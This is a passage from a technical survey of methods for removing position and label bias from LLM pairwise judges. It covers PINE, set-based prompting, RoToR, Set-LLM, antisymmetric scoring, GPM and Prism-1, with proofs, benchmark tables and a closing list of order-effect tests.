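With two answers, PINE's scores matter only for tokens after the answers, including any explanation the judge writes, because a token inside one answer has only one other answer to place. With three or more, PINE also needs scores to order the other answers for a token inside an answer. Each head in each layer calculates its own scores, so answer a may be nearer to a token in one head and answer b in another.

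PINE puts the more important answer nearer because RoPE tends to favour nearby text. When Wang and colleagues instead put the more important documents farther away in a test of question answering from documents, accuracy fell. Leaving the documents in their input positions lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points with 10 documents and 1.5 with 20, but removed the guarantee that input order would not affect the output.

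For any one token, PINE's positions resemble those in training, because no two tokens share a position and the attending token comes after the other tokens it attends to. The two-way attention differs more from training. After the first layer, the vector for "Lyon" contains information about the whole of a. When "Paris" attends to "Lyon" in the second layer, it indirectly receives information about "France", a later word in its own answer. The causal mask used in training prevents this.

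### Why the output cannot depend on order

The proof shows, one layer at a time, that each token has the same vector whether the prompt lists a first or b first.

1. Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on the token itself. "Paris" therefore starts with the same vector in both prompts.
2. Assume that the vectors entering a given layer are the same in both prompts. The projections then give each token the same query, key and value.
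3. The importance scores depend only on these queries and keys, so they are the same too. The scores and the word order within each answer determine the new positions, which therefore also match.
4. The mask depends only on which answer each token belongs to and on word order within it. Each token therefore attends to the same tokens with the same weights and gets the same sum.
5. The feed-forward and normalisation steps process each token separately, so the vectors leaving the layer are the same in both prompts.
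6. These vectors enter the next layer, where steps 2 to 5 apply again. After the last layer, the verdict token has the same vector in both prompts, and therefore the same probabilities.

If the judge writes an explanation, the argument applies to each new token. At temperature 0 the two explanations are identical. A judge that samples may still write different explanations in two runs, but it draws them from the same probabilities.

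The proof assumes that no scores are tied. If some are, the program needs another way to order the answers, and falling back on their input order breaks the invariance. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that ties do occur. Attention values calculated without position encoding lie close together, and bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, cannot always distinguish them. With 30 documents, only 17.3 scores were distinct on average. Ties should be rarer with two answers, since there are only two scores to compare, but Yoon and colleagues did not test judging.

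### Blocking attention between the answers

A simpler way to satisfy both conditions is to process the answers separately until the verdict. Parallel context windows (PCW), introduced by Ratner and colleagues in 2023, blocks all attention between the answers and gives them the same positions. The tokens after the answers attend to both. Structured prompting, by Hao and colleagues, has a similar layout but also reduces the attention from generated tokens to each answer by a factor equal to the number of answers.

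Set-based prompting, by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, uses the same basic design. Despite its name, it changes the attention mask and positions, not the wording of the prompt. In the example, the tokens of a would take positions 5 and 6, those of b would take 5 to 7, and the verdict token would take 8.

Giving the answers the same position numbers would make the judge order-invariant even if the answers could attend to each other, provided the causal mask used those numbers. But "Paris" would then attend to "I", which has the same position, and two tokens never share a position in training. Blocking attention between the answers avoids this for tokens inside them, so only the tokens after the answers attend to duplicate positions.

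When attention between the answers is blocked, the model can compare them only in the tokens that follow them. In an ordinary prompt, the vectors for the second answer can also reflect how it differs from the first. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy may fall because the model does less computation, has less information about each answer and receives unfamiliar input.

The design slightly reduces the computation needed for attention. It could also save computation when a developer compares many answers to one question. Since an answer's vectors no longer depend on the other answer in the pair, the developer could calculate them once and reuse them in every comparison.

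Starting both answers at the same position can introduce a length effect. In set-based prompting, the text after the answers begins right after the longer one ends. If the answers have 50 and 200 tokens, the shorter one ends 151 places before the next token, while the longer one ends one place before it. This gap is the same in both orders, but a model that favours nearby text might prefer the longer answer.

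McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested set-based prompting on two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, with models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On CommonsenseQA, they ran each ordinary model with the options in two orders. With set-based prompting, the accuracy of every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct fell between the share of questions the ordinary model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. This test is lenient because the range is wide for a model whose answers change with the order. A stricter test on MMLU compared set-based prompting with all 24 orders of the four options. Llama 2 did at least as well with set-based prompting as with the middle half of the orders, but Llama 3 did as badly as with its worst order.

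Instruction tuning also seemed to help less under set-based prompting. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 normally did better than the base model, but the two were almost equal with set-based prompting. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did not cover inputs changed in this way. This is a concern for judges, which usually rely on instruction tuning to follow the prompt.

Wang and colleagues compared PINE with the blocking methods on RewardBench. The first row below shows the average of two accuracies for the unmodified judge, one with the better answer always first and one with it always second. All figures are percentages.

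| Method | Llama-3-8B: reasoning pairs | Llama-3-8B: full set | Qwen1.5-7B: reasoning pairs | Qwen1.5-7B: full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, order-averaged | 73.15 | 66.9 | 58.2 | 60.5 |
| PCW | 56.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| Structured prompting | 55.4 | 60.8 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| PINE | 73.4 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

PCW and structured prompting lost 5 to 6 points on the full set. On reasoning pairs, both judges scored only a little above chance with either method. The loss depends on the material, and PCW outscored PINE on the harder chat pairs, by 46.8% to 41.5% with Llama-3-8B and 42.0% to 38.7% with Qwen1.5-7B.

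Training can reduce the mismatch. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on inputs in the set-based format significantly improves accuracy in that format. A contrastive loss, which pushes the correct option's score above the others by a margin, worked better than the standard loss. Set-LLM, a later model, has order invariance built in during training.

### RoToR's single fixed order

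Yoon and colleagues see a different problem in PINE. It can arrange the candidates differently for every attending token, head and layer, which the model never encounters in training. Their method, RoToR, sorts the candidates once, by a rule that ignores their input order. The simplest version sorts them lexically, which is like alphabetical sorting but compares the model's tokens instead of letters.

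For tokens inside a candidate, RoToR rotates the sorted list so that this candidate comes last. If the sorted list is A, B, C, the tokens of A use the order B, C, A, and the tokens of B use C, A, B. Tokens after the candidates always use A, B, C.

With two answers, RoToR's rotation gives words inside the answers the same positions as PINE does. The methods differ only for tokens after the answers. For those tokens, the nearer answer is the higher-scoring one in PINE and the one later in the sorted list in RoToR. RoToR could therefore turn a preference for nearby text into a preference for certain opening words. The verdict would be order-invariant but still biased, as it is when a developer sorts the answers before an ordinary call.

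Yoon and colleagues tested these methods on question answering and MMLU. The document scores below are averages over different positions of the document that contains the answer. The MMLU column gives the average accuracy across different orders of the options, followed by the standard deviation. All figures are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | 10 documents | 30 documents | MMLU |
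|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.6 | 52.8 | 65.5 ± 1.0 |
| PCW | 12.2 | 2.0 | 56.1 ± 1.1 |
| Set-based prompting | 42.5 | 14.1 | 31.6 ± 0.8 |
| PINE | 58.8 | 54.3 | 63.6 ± 0.7 |
| RoToR, lexical sorting | 61.5 | 59.2 | 62.8 ± 0.7 |

The blocking methods did much worse as the number of documents grew, while RoToR lost only about 2 points. On the MMLU questions, which are closer to pairwise judging because they have four options each, both PINE and RoToR were less accurate than the unmodified model. Set-based prompting did far worse than in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' tests, which used older models and options without letters, so its accuracy seems to depend strongly on the model and prompt.

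Some MMLU options, such as "None of the above", make sense only in a particular place in the list. Yoon and colleagues therefore also tried running both the ordinary model and RoToR and taking the more confident answer, with a bonus for the ordinary model. This raised average accuracy to 65.7%, about the same as the ordinary model alone, but accuracy varied between orders almost as much as it did with the ordinary model.

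RoToR should save little time over PINE in pairwise judging, where both methods have only two segments to sort. It cut PINE's running time by 43% with 30 documents but by only 10% with four options.

RoToR's results also show that a mathematical guarantee needs checking in practice. Its lexical sorting produced no ties on the document test, yet with 20 documents its accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 61.4% depending on the relevant document's position. Set-based prompting scored 26.3% at every position. Rounding may explain RoToR's variation, because computers add numbers with limited precision and a sum can change slightly with the order of its terms.

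### PINE's gains on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs by 8 to 10 points in most cases. Their baseline randomizes the position of the better answer in each pair, so over many pairs its accuracy should be close to the mean of the accuracies with the better answer always first and always second. For Llama-3-8B, that mean is 73.15%, but the shuffled baseline scored 65.3%, lower than with either fixed order. PINE scored 73.4%, a reported gain of 8.1 points over the shuffled baseline but only 0.25 points above the mean.

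The table repeats this calculation for all nine judges. Scores are percentages and gains are in percentage points. The last column gives the gain over the order-averaged accuracy on the full set.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Order-averaged | Shuffled | PINE | Gain over shuffled | Gain over order-averaged | Full-set gain over order-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
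| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.15 | 65.3 | 73.4 | +8.1 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.05 | 78.9 | 87.6 | +8.7 | +3.55 | +0.15 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.25 | 48.4 | 60.1 | +11.7 | +9.85 | +1.65 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.55 | 54.1 | 61.0 | +6.9 | +8.45 | +5.15 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.20 | 59.3 | 63.0 | +3.7 | +4.80 | +1.00 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 75.95 | 66.8 | 76.7 | +9.9 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
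| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.85 | 68.2 | 69.0 | +0.8 | −6.85 | −2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.85 | 85.5 | 91.3 | +5.8 | +6.45 | +0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.50 | 78.0 | 86.2 | +8.2 | +4.70 | +1.45 |

On reasoning pairs, PINE's average gain is 7.1 points over the shuffled baseline and 3.6 points over the order-averaged accuracy. On the full set, the average gain over the order-averaged accuracy is 0.8 points. The full-set score weights four categories equally, so almost all of this gain comes from the reasoning pairs, and the average change across the other three categories (ordinary chat, harder chat and safety) is close to zero.

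For four of the nine judges, the shuffled score is below both fixed-order scores. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 27.6% of reasoning pairs when the answers swapped places, and the identity given earlier implies that it was right in both orders on about 59% of pairs. To score 65.3% in the shuffled run, it must have been right on only about a fifth of the pairs where its verdict depended on order. Random placement should make it right on about half of them.

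This estimate is rough because the reported flip rates are not always consistent with the accuracies. Qwen1.5-4B reportedly changed its verdict on 12.7% of reasoning pairs, yet its accuracy differed by 19.5 points between orders. Wang and colleagues do not explain the low shuffled scores.

They do comment on Qwen1.5-72B, whose full-set score fell by about a point even against the shuffled baseline. They suspect this model was poorly trained, because it did no better than the 32B model in ordinary inference. Measured against the order-averaged accuracy, it lost nearly 7 points on reasoning pairs, a loss that is hard to see in the comparison with the low shuffled score. The newer Qwen2.5-72B gained 6.45 points on the same pairs, which is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm it.

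Wang and colleagues examined errors on the harder chat and safety pairs and found that PINE made the judges slightly worse at following instructions. Some judges answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses, or gave a verdict in the wrong format. On safety prompts, they also put too much weight on helpfulness. The format errors suggest that the unfamiliar attention pattern impairs the judges' performance.

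Small judges can lose much more. On ordinary chat pairs, Qwen1.5-1.8B's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 30.0%. Wang and colleagues point out that position bias pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50%, so removing it can hurt a judge whose content preferences are usually wrong. Swap-and-average can hurt such a judge for the same reason.

All these judges date from 2024. PINE may improve the strongest recent judges less, because they seldom change their verdicts when the answers swap places. It also requires control of the model's attention calculation, so a developer cannot apply it to a judge available only through an ordinary API.

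### PINE compared with judging both orders

Wang and colleagues also compared PINE with permutation, which runs the judge in each order and combines the results.

| Judge | Pairs | Order-averaged (%) | Permutation (%) | PINE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | full set | 66.9 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | reasoning | 73.15 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | full set | 60.5 | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | reasoning | 58.2 | 58.2 | 63.0 |

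On the full set, PINE leads permutation by only 0.8 and 0.2 points. Its leads on reasoning pairs are larger, at 4.4 and 4.8 points, but the Llama-3-8B lead depends on a weak permutation result. Settling that model's disagreements with a coin toss should give 73.15%, almost the same as PINE. For Qwen1.5-7B, permutation matches the order-averaged accuracy, so PINE's lead on reasoning pairs is more convincing.

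Permutation may do better with a different prompt or a different way of combining results. The judges in this test wrote a short explanation before the verdict, which usually leaves little information in the verdict's probabilities. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B with swap-and-average scored 5 to 10 points above its order-averaged accuracy on RewardBench. PINE gave Llama-3-8B no such gain on the full set, although the two tests used different versions of the model.

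PINE does not save time in its current form either. Judging a pair took about twice as long as with ordinary inference, which is roughly the time needed to judge both orders. With 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as ordinary inference. Its memory use was similar to that of ordinary inference, and the 70B model ran on the same three GPUs.

Much of the delay may come from the software. Wang and colleagues' published code uses a slow loop, handles one prompt at a time and does not support vLLM or FlashAttention, two common tools for running models faster. A developer who already uses these tools could therefore find the method more than twice as slow as their current setup. With two answers, only two arrangements are possible for the tokens that follow, so a better implementation could reduce the delay by preparing both in advance.

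### Labels on the answers

PINE's proof covers reordering two fixed pieces of text in the prompt, but not changing the text itself, such as by attaching a new letter to an answer. PINE's code takes the text before the answers, a list of the answers, and the text after them. It allows no text between the answers, so a heading such as "Assistant A" has to be part of an answer's text.

The ordinary swap keeps each letter in its slot, turning "A: Paris, France" and "B: I think Lyon" into "A: I think Lyon" and "B: Paris, France". The labelled answers are now different texts, so the proof does not guarantee that the judge will pick the same answer. A preference for the letter "A" works like the first-slot bias in the constant-bias model. If this preference outweighs the content preference, the judge picks whichever answer is labelled A, even though PINE has removed every effect of position.

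If each letter moves with its answer, the proof applies and the output letter stays the same, but such a swap cannot reveal label bias.

Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that labels matter in practice. In their document test, they removed the effect of document numbers, and set-based prompting scored the same wherever the relevant document stood. On MMLU, where the model answers with a letter, the same method scored 31.1% with the options in their original order and 33.0% with them reversed. PCW's accuracy varied as much between orders as the unmodified model's. The scores most likely varied because the letters stayed in place while the options moved.

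The size of the remaining label bias in judging is unknown. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench's "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" headings and report one PINE score per judge, without separating pairs by which letter the better answer had. In one of their examples, the letters seem to have moved with the answers when the order was swapped. The longer of two answers about the creators of Superman is Assistant B's before the swap, and the judge still describes Assistant B's answer as more detailed afterward. If all the tests worked this way, they could not detect label bias, which accounted for much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

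McIlroy-Young and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the labels. They put each option in quotation marks and chose the one the model was most likely to generate. This works for short options but is less practical for a judge, which would have to score the full text of two long answers. Labels also seem to help the model. When the researchers put numbers back on the options, accuracy improved in every order, but the guarantee no longer held.

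A developer who keeps the letter labels can run PINE under both labellings and average the probabilities. At PINE's current speed, this would take about as long as four ordinary calls. Ordinary swap-and-average takes two calls, and it offsets position bias and label bias together because the responses swap places while the letters stay where they are.

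## Models trained with order invariance built in

PINE and RoToR guarantee that answer order cannot affect the verdict, but they run a model with an attention pattern it was not trained on. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected pretrained models to tolerate such changes with little loss, but recent instruction-tuned models seem less robust. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied set-based prompting to Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B without further training, and the two models answered only about half of the questions correctly.

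A developer can instead change the model's attention mechanism and then fine-tune the modified model. The architecture makes the model order-invariant, so training only has to restore accuracy and needs no swapped copies or consistency reward.

### Restoring accuracy by training

*Order Independence With Finetuning* tested this with Llama-2-7B, using MMLU questions in the set-based format. Let p be the average log-probability per token of the correct option, and n the highest such value among the wrong options. The contrastive loss is

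L = max(0, m − (p − n))

and reaches zero once the correct option leads by the margin m. On CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data, the fine-tuned model's set-based accuracy exceeded the share of questions that the original model got right in at least one of two orders. Practice with multiple-choice questions may explain part of this gain. But a model fine-tuned on ordinary prompts did worse in the set-based format, so training in the right format also mattered. Standard cross-entropy loss, which only raises the probability of the correct text, lowered accuracy.

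Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used distillation to adapt three models that process images and text. They gave the reorderable parts of each prompt shared positions and blocked attention between them, except when the parts being swapped were an image and its question, which could attend to each other. The original model answered about 1,600 multiple-choice questions, each in one order, and the modified model learned to match the original's probabilities. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

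The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all orders and eight test settings. Fine-tuning here means training all the language model's weights on the correct answers.

| Model | Original, one order | Original, majority vote | Changed attention, no training | Changed attention, fine-tuned | Changed attention, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
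| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 69.7 |

Distillation added nearly 3 points for each model, while fine-tuning left two of the three slightly worse than their untrained versions. Distillation also beat majority voting for two of the three models, with one run per question instead of 2 to 24. None of the eight settings involved judging written answers.

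The teacher's order bias matters less here than in ordinary distillation. An order-invariant student cannot learn to favour a position, so if the better answer appears equally often in each position in the training data, the teacher's bias mostly adds noise to the targets.

### How Set-LLM represents two answers

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) removes all order information from the prompt and then adds back only what the model needs. Set position encoding restores the word order within each answer, and a set mask stops words in one answer from attending to words in another.

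In the earlier example, a is "Paris, France" and b is "I think Lyon". Set-LLM numbers both answers from 5, right after the question, so a has positions 5 and 6 and b has positions 5 to 7. The next token gets position 10, as in an ordinary prompt, because Set-LLM reserves enough positions for both answers combined. As in set-based prompting, the longer answer ends nearer to the verdict.

Positions alone are not enough. Suppose one answer is "Paris is great" and the other is "London is awful". Exchanging "great" and "awful" leaves every word with the same position number, so a model in which all words attend to one another could not tell the two prompts apart. The set mask prevents this:

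Mᵢⱼ = 0 if tokens i and j are in different answers, and 1 otherwise

A zero blocks attention, so "Great" can attend to "Paris" but not to "London". Generated tokens attend to the whole prompt and to earlier generated tokens.

Unlike set-based prompting, Set-LLM lets the question's tokens attend to the answers that follow. Information can therefore pass from answer b to the question in one layer and from the question to answer a in the next. The answers can influence each other indirectly, and equally in both directions.

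Egressy and Stühmer's main theorem states that reordering the answers reorders a layer's output vectors without changing them. Let each row of X be a token's vector, and let P be the matrix that moves the rows when the answers swap. Each token keeps its position number, so the swapped prompt enters the layer as PX. The attention weights A depend only on the vectors and the mask, both of which move with the tokens, so they become PAPᵀ. With the value projection W, the output is

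(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW)

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. As in PINE's proof, this carries through every layer to the verdict token, which does not move.

The other theorem shows that, for prompts without a set of alternatives, Set-LLM reduces to a model with ordinary positions and a prefix mask, which lets all prompt tokens attend to one another. This mask differs from the causal attention used in pretraining, so Set-LLM needs training even for ordinary prompts. Neither theorem is about accuracy.

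### Set-LLM's training and accuracy

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA in all attention and feed-forward layers. They first trained each model on about 10,000 instruction-following examples from UltraFeedback, then separately on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts didn't label the options with letters or numbers, and the models learned to generate the text of the correct option. Training one model on one benchmark took one to four hours on a single GPU.

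PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, is the closest of the four tests to pairwise judging because each question has two options. The table gives results in per cent. The share of changed answers is calculated from the identity given earlier. The ordinary models went through the same two training stages.

| Base model | Ordinary: order-averaged accuracy | Ordinary: consistent accuracy | Ordinary: changed answers | Majority vote | Set-LLM accuracy |
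|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 84.0 | 77.3 | 13.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 89.5 | 6.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.6 | 71.3 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.9 | 81.7 | 10.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8 | 86.3 | 9.0 | 90.8 | 91.6 |

Set-LLM's accuracy was on average 1.3 points above the ordinary models' order-averaged accuracy. It led majority voting by the same margin, as expected, because a majority vote over two orders amounts to declaring a tie when the answers disagree and breaking it with a coin toss. Egressy and Stühmer did not test swap-and-average, which would be a harder comparison because it could add up to half the share of changed answers, which is 3 to 8 points for these models.

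Across the four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's accuracy averaged over orders in 18 of 20 cases, and it beat majority voting in 16. Three of its four losses to voting were on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options.

Much of the gain seems to come from two-way attention rather than order invariance. Egressy and Stühmer also trained a version of Gemma 2B with a prefix mask, which allows two-way attention within the prompt. This version kept ordinary positions, so it was still sensitive to order, but it achieved about half of Set-LLM's gain on every benchmark. The UltraFeedback stage also raised Set-LLM's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 57.8% to 65.0%, while the ordinary model gained only about a point.

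They also trained Gemma 2B on one benchmark and tested it on the other three. Set-LLM was more accurate than both the ordinary model and majority voting in 10 of the 12 tests. Set-LLM is order-invariant by construction, so its invariance also holds on unfamiliar material, whereas consistency that a judge learns from examples may not.

Evaluating Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge took 365 seconds with Set-LLM and 358 with the ordinary model. Majority voting over 24 orders took 8,621 seconds, but comparing two answers would require only two runs. All the timed runs used 32-bit numbers, so the times do not show how much slower Set-LLM is than an ordinary model in the faster 16-bit format.

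The extra precision guards against the rounding differences described earlier. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of these differences by running LLaVA, with shared positions and blocked attention, on 75 questions in all 24 orders. It gave the same answer in every order on 93.3% of questions in bfloat16 and on all of them with 32-bit numbers. Fixing the order of the attention calculation by content also gave 100% in bfloat16. Rounding matters less with two items. On 1,000 questions about two images, the three models gave the same answer in both orders 98.2 to 99.5% of the time.

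A developer can get the same protection by sorting the two answers before each call. With an order-invariant judge, the sorting rule can affect the result only through rounding, which is not true of an ordinary judge.

Egressy and Stühmer tested Set-LLM only on multiple-choice questions, although they present judging as a main use for it. Those questions have short options and one correct answer, whereas a judge often compares long answers that are both partly right.

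### Order invariance by subtraction

A scoring rule can also be order-invariant by algebra, whatever happens inside the model. Let g(a,b) be any score that a model gives to the prompt with a first. Define h(a,b) = g(a,b) − g(b,a), and let the probability that a wins be p(a,b) = σ(h(a,b)). Then

h(b,a) = g(b,a) − g(a,b) = −h(a,b)

p(b,a) = σ(−h(a,b)) = 1 − p(a,b)

This is the condition for an order-invariant judge, and it holds however biased g is. Suppose g is an ordinary judge's log-odds for the first slot, with the earlier values s = 0.5 and b = 1.2. Then g is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 with the better answer first and −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7 with the worse answer first. The difference, h, is 1.0, which is twice the content preference, because the bias cancels. Halving h gives the better answer's average log-odds over the two orders, so this method is a form of swap-and-average.

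The advantage comes from training on h directly, with the loss −ln σ(h) when a is better. This loss scores the combined verdict that the developer will use, whereas swap augmentation scores each order separately. The form can represent any order-invariant judge, because if the judge has log-odds h, setting g = h/2 reproduces it. Each comparison takes two passes, both in training and in use.

The idea is older than language-model judges. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a 2010 statistical model by Pahikkala and colleagues with the same symmetry. For language models, the gains from swap-and-average are the closest evidence of what subtraction can achieve, but those tests combined the outputs of judges that had not been trained on the difference.

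### Encoding each answer once

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid the second pass over the pair. Their General Preference Model (GPM) reads the question with one answer at a time and turns each answer into a vector. In the simplest version, the vectors have two numbers, and the score is

s(a,b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of numbers. The model adds up their scores, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the question. In matrix form, s(a,b) = (R vₐ) · v_b, where R is skew-symmetric, meaning that Rᵀ = −R. Hence

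s(b,a) = (R v_b) · vₐ = v_b · (Rᵀ vₐ) = −s(a,b)

p(b,a) = σ(−s(a,b)) = 1 − p(a,b)

Suppose vₐ = (0.8, 0.6), v_b = (0.6, 0.8) and the weight is 5. Then s(a,b) = 5 × (0.64 − 0.36) = 1.4, and a wins with probability 0.80. After the swap, s(b,a) = 5 × (0.36 − 0.64) = −1.4, and b wins with probability 0.20.

If the second number is always 1, the score becomes a₁ − b₁, the difference between two separate quality scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use. GPM can represent a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which Bradley–Terry cannot. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle produce such a cycle, and each answer beats the next 70% of the time if the weight is 1.

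With two numbers per answer, however, no fourth answer can beat all three answers in a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) argues that GPM is limited at any fixed vector length when a cycle is combined with a dominant answer. In this four-answer case, two more numbers per answer are enough, because they can hold an ordinary quality score.

Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and a Bradley–Terry model on about 80,000 pairs and tested both on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B, GPM's accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for the Bradley–Terry model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%. The GPM results are for whichever of four vector lengths scored highest on RewardBench itself. With vectors of length two, GPM scored 80.3% and 91.4%. Both models are order-invariant, so removing order bias can't explain GPM's higher accuracy.

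GPM encodes each answer separately, so comparing ten answers takes ten encodings, while a pairwise judge that sees all 45 pairs in both orders needs 90 calls. But no answer can affect how GPM reads another. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) points out that a model that reads the candidates together can use one to interpret another, but then their order can affect its judgment.

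How much accuracy a model loses by reading parts of its input separately depends on the task. When Cheng and colleagues blocked attention between an image and the question about it, accuracy fell by 16 points on average. Two answers to the same question depend on each other much less, and Teng and colleagues found almost no loss when they trained a model, Prism-1, to score options separately. Prism-1 reads the question with one option at a time, is asked whether the option is correct, and scores it by the log-odds of "yes". For two options, this is again a Bradley–Terry model.

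Prism-1, Set-LLM and an ordinary model were trained on the same 9,100 questions, with the options shuffled for the ordinary model. Accuracy is averaged over five sets of questions with 2 to 20 options, and an answer counts as changed if it differs after the options are shuffled once.

| Base model | Ordinary: accuracy (%) | Ordinary: changed answers (%) | Prism-1: accuracy (%) | Prism-1: changed answers (%) |
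|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.4 | 7.1 | 79.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 7.4 | 78.0 | 0 |

Set-LLM was 4.0 and 5.9 points less accurate than Prism-1 on the two models. This contrasts with Egressy and Stühmer's results, although Set-LLM may have scored lower here because it lacked an UltraFeedback stage. Teng and colleagues attribute the gap to attention within each option, where Prism-1 keeps the left-to-right pattern from pretraining and Set-LLM replaces it. An order-invariant judge should probably keep left-to-right attention within each answer too. The evidence for this is indirect, because most of the questions concerned topics, customer requests and software tools. Choosing the preferred response was only one of 12 domains in one of the five sets of questions.

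### What the inverse-permutation result proves

An ordinary judge could in principle become order-invariant by sorting the answers internally before comparing them. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model with a causal mask can do this. Their simplified model had to reconstruct the original order of a sequence within its layers, given the shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle.

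They prove that a model with a causal mask cannot restore a shuffled input to its original order, however many layers it has. Suppose the original order is a, b and the input is b, a. To restore the order, the model must put a in the first slot, but the causal mask prevents that slot from receiving information from later slots. So for any shuffle that moves at least one item, there is some sequence the model cannot restore.

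Without the mask, two layers are enough. Alur and colleagues confirmed this on sequences of ten items, where the error was about 2.5 with the mask, the level of random guessing, and 0.00015 without it. They also prove that two layers are enough with the mask if blank "scratch" tokens follow the input, because the model can build the sorted copy there, after every item has appeared.

This result leaves open whether an ordinary judge can be order-invariant. A judge has to give the same verdict in both orders, not produce a sorted copy of the answers, and its verdict token can attend to both answers. The mask allows the second answer to draw on the first but does not force it to, so a causal model could learn to score each answer independently and then compare the scores. Real prompts also have instructions after the answers, and a judge that reasons writes many more tokens, all of which could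 hold intermediate computation. Alur and colleagues' model also lacks feed-forward layers and uses a particular input format.

The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on examples will produce them. In Teng and colleagues' test, the ordinary models still changed 5.6% and 6.0% of their answers after three rounds of training on shuffled options. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe pairwise models as highly asymmetric even after shuffled training. More data or a better loss might reduce this sensitivity to order further, so it is still unknown whether an ordinary judge can learn full invariance.

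### Obstacles to adoption

All the trained methods require access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. With an open model, the training also has to be repeated whenever the developer changes the base model.

Set-LLM needs custom attention code in both training and use. Because the question's tokens attend to the answers, a developer also cannot use the common optimization of processing the question once and reusing the result for other pairs. GPM and Prism-1 are easier to run. GPM adds only a small output layer to an ordinary model. Prism-1 uses a special mask to score all the options in one pass, but standard software can compute the same scores with a separate ordinary pass over the question and each option.

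Order invariance is harder to build into a judge that writes out its reasoning. GPM and Prism-1 output a score without an explanation. A developer could have the model reason about each answer before scoring it, as the separate-scoring judges in *J1* do, but the model could not compare the answers in its reasoning.

Set-LLM can generate text after reading both answers, but it must have a way to refer to each one. In its multiple-choice tests, the model named an option by repeating it in full, which is impractical for long answers. Labeling the answers "A" and "B" would bring back label bias. When Teng and colleagues changed the letters but kept the options in place, their ordinary models changed 9.1% and 14.0% of answers before training and 5.4% and 3.8% afterwards.

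Assigning the letters by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, would make the verdict invariant but could favour whichever answer gets the letter the model prefers. Teng and colleagues found a similar problem when they sorted the options for an ordinary model. Switching from A–Z to Z–A changed 7.2% and 8.5% of its answers. Averaging over both labellings, as with PINE, would cancel a preference for a letter but would again require a second call.

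## Testing a judge for the order effects that remain

A developer should test a judge for order effects before relying on it, whether the judge learned to ignore order or has a mathematical guarantee that it will. Even a guaranteed judge needs testing because a programming error can break the guarantee. The table lists six tests in a practical sequence.

| Test | What changes between runs | What a failure means |
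|---|---|---|
| 1. Both orders | The candidates swap slots, and each letter stays in its slot | Position, labels or random variation affects the verdict |
| 2. Same answer twice | Both slots hold the same text | The judge favours a slot or letter when the content gives no reason to |
| 3. Labels only | The letters swap, and the candidates stay in place | Label bias |
| 4. Order only | The candidates swap slots and keep their letters | Position bias |
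| 5. Repeats | Nothing | Some of the disagreement in the other tests is random |
| 6. Harder and newer pairs | The questions and answers | The earlier results do not carry over to this material |

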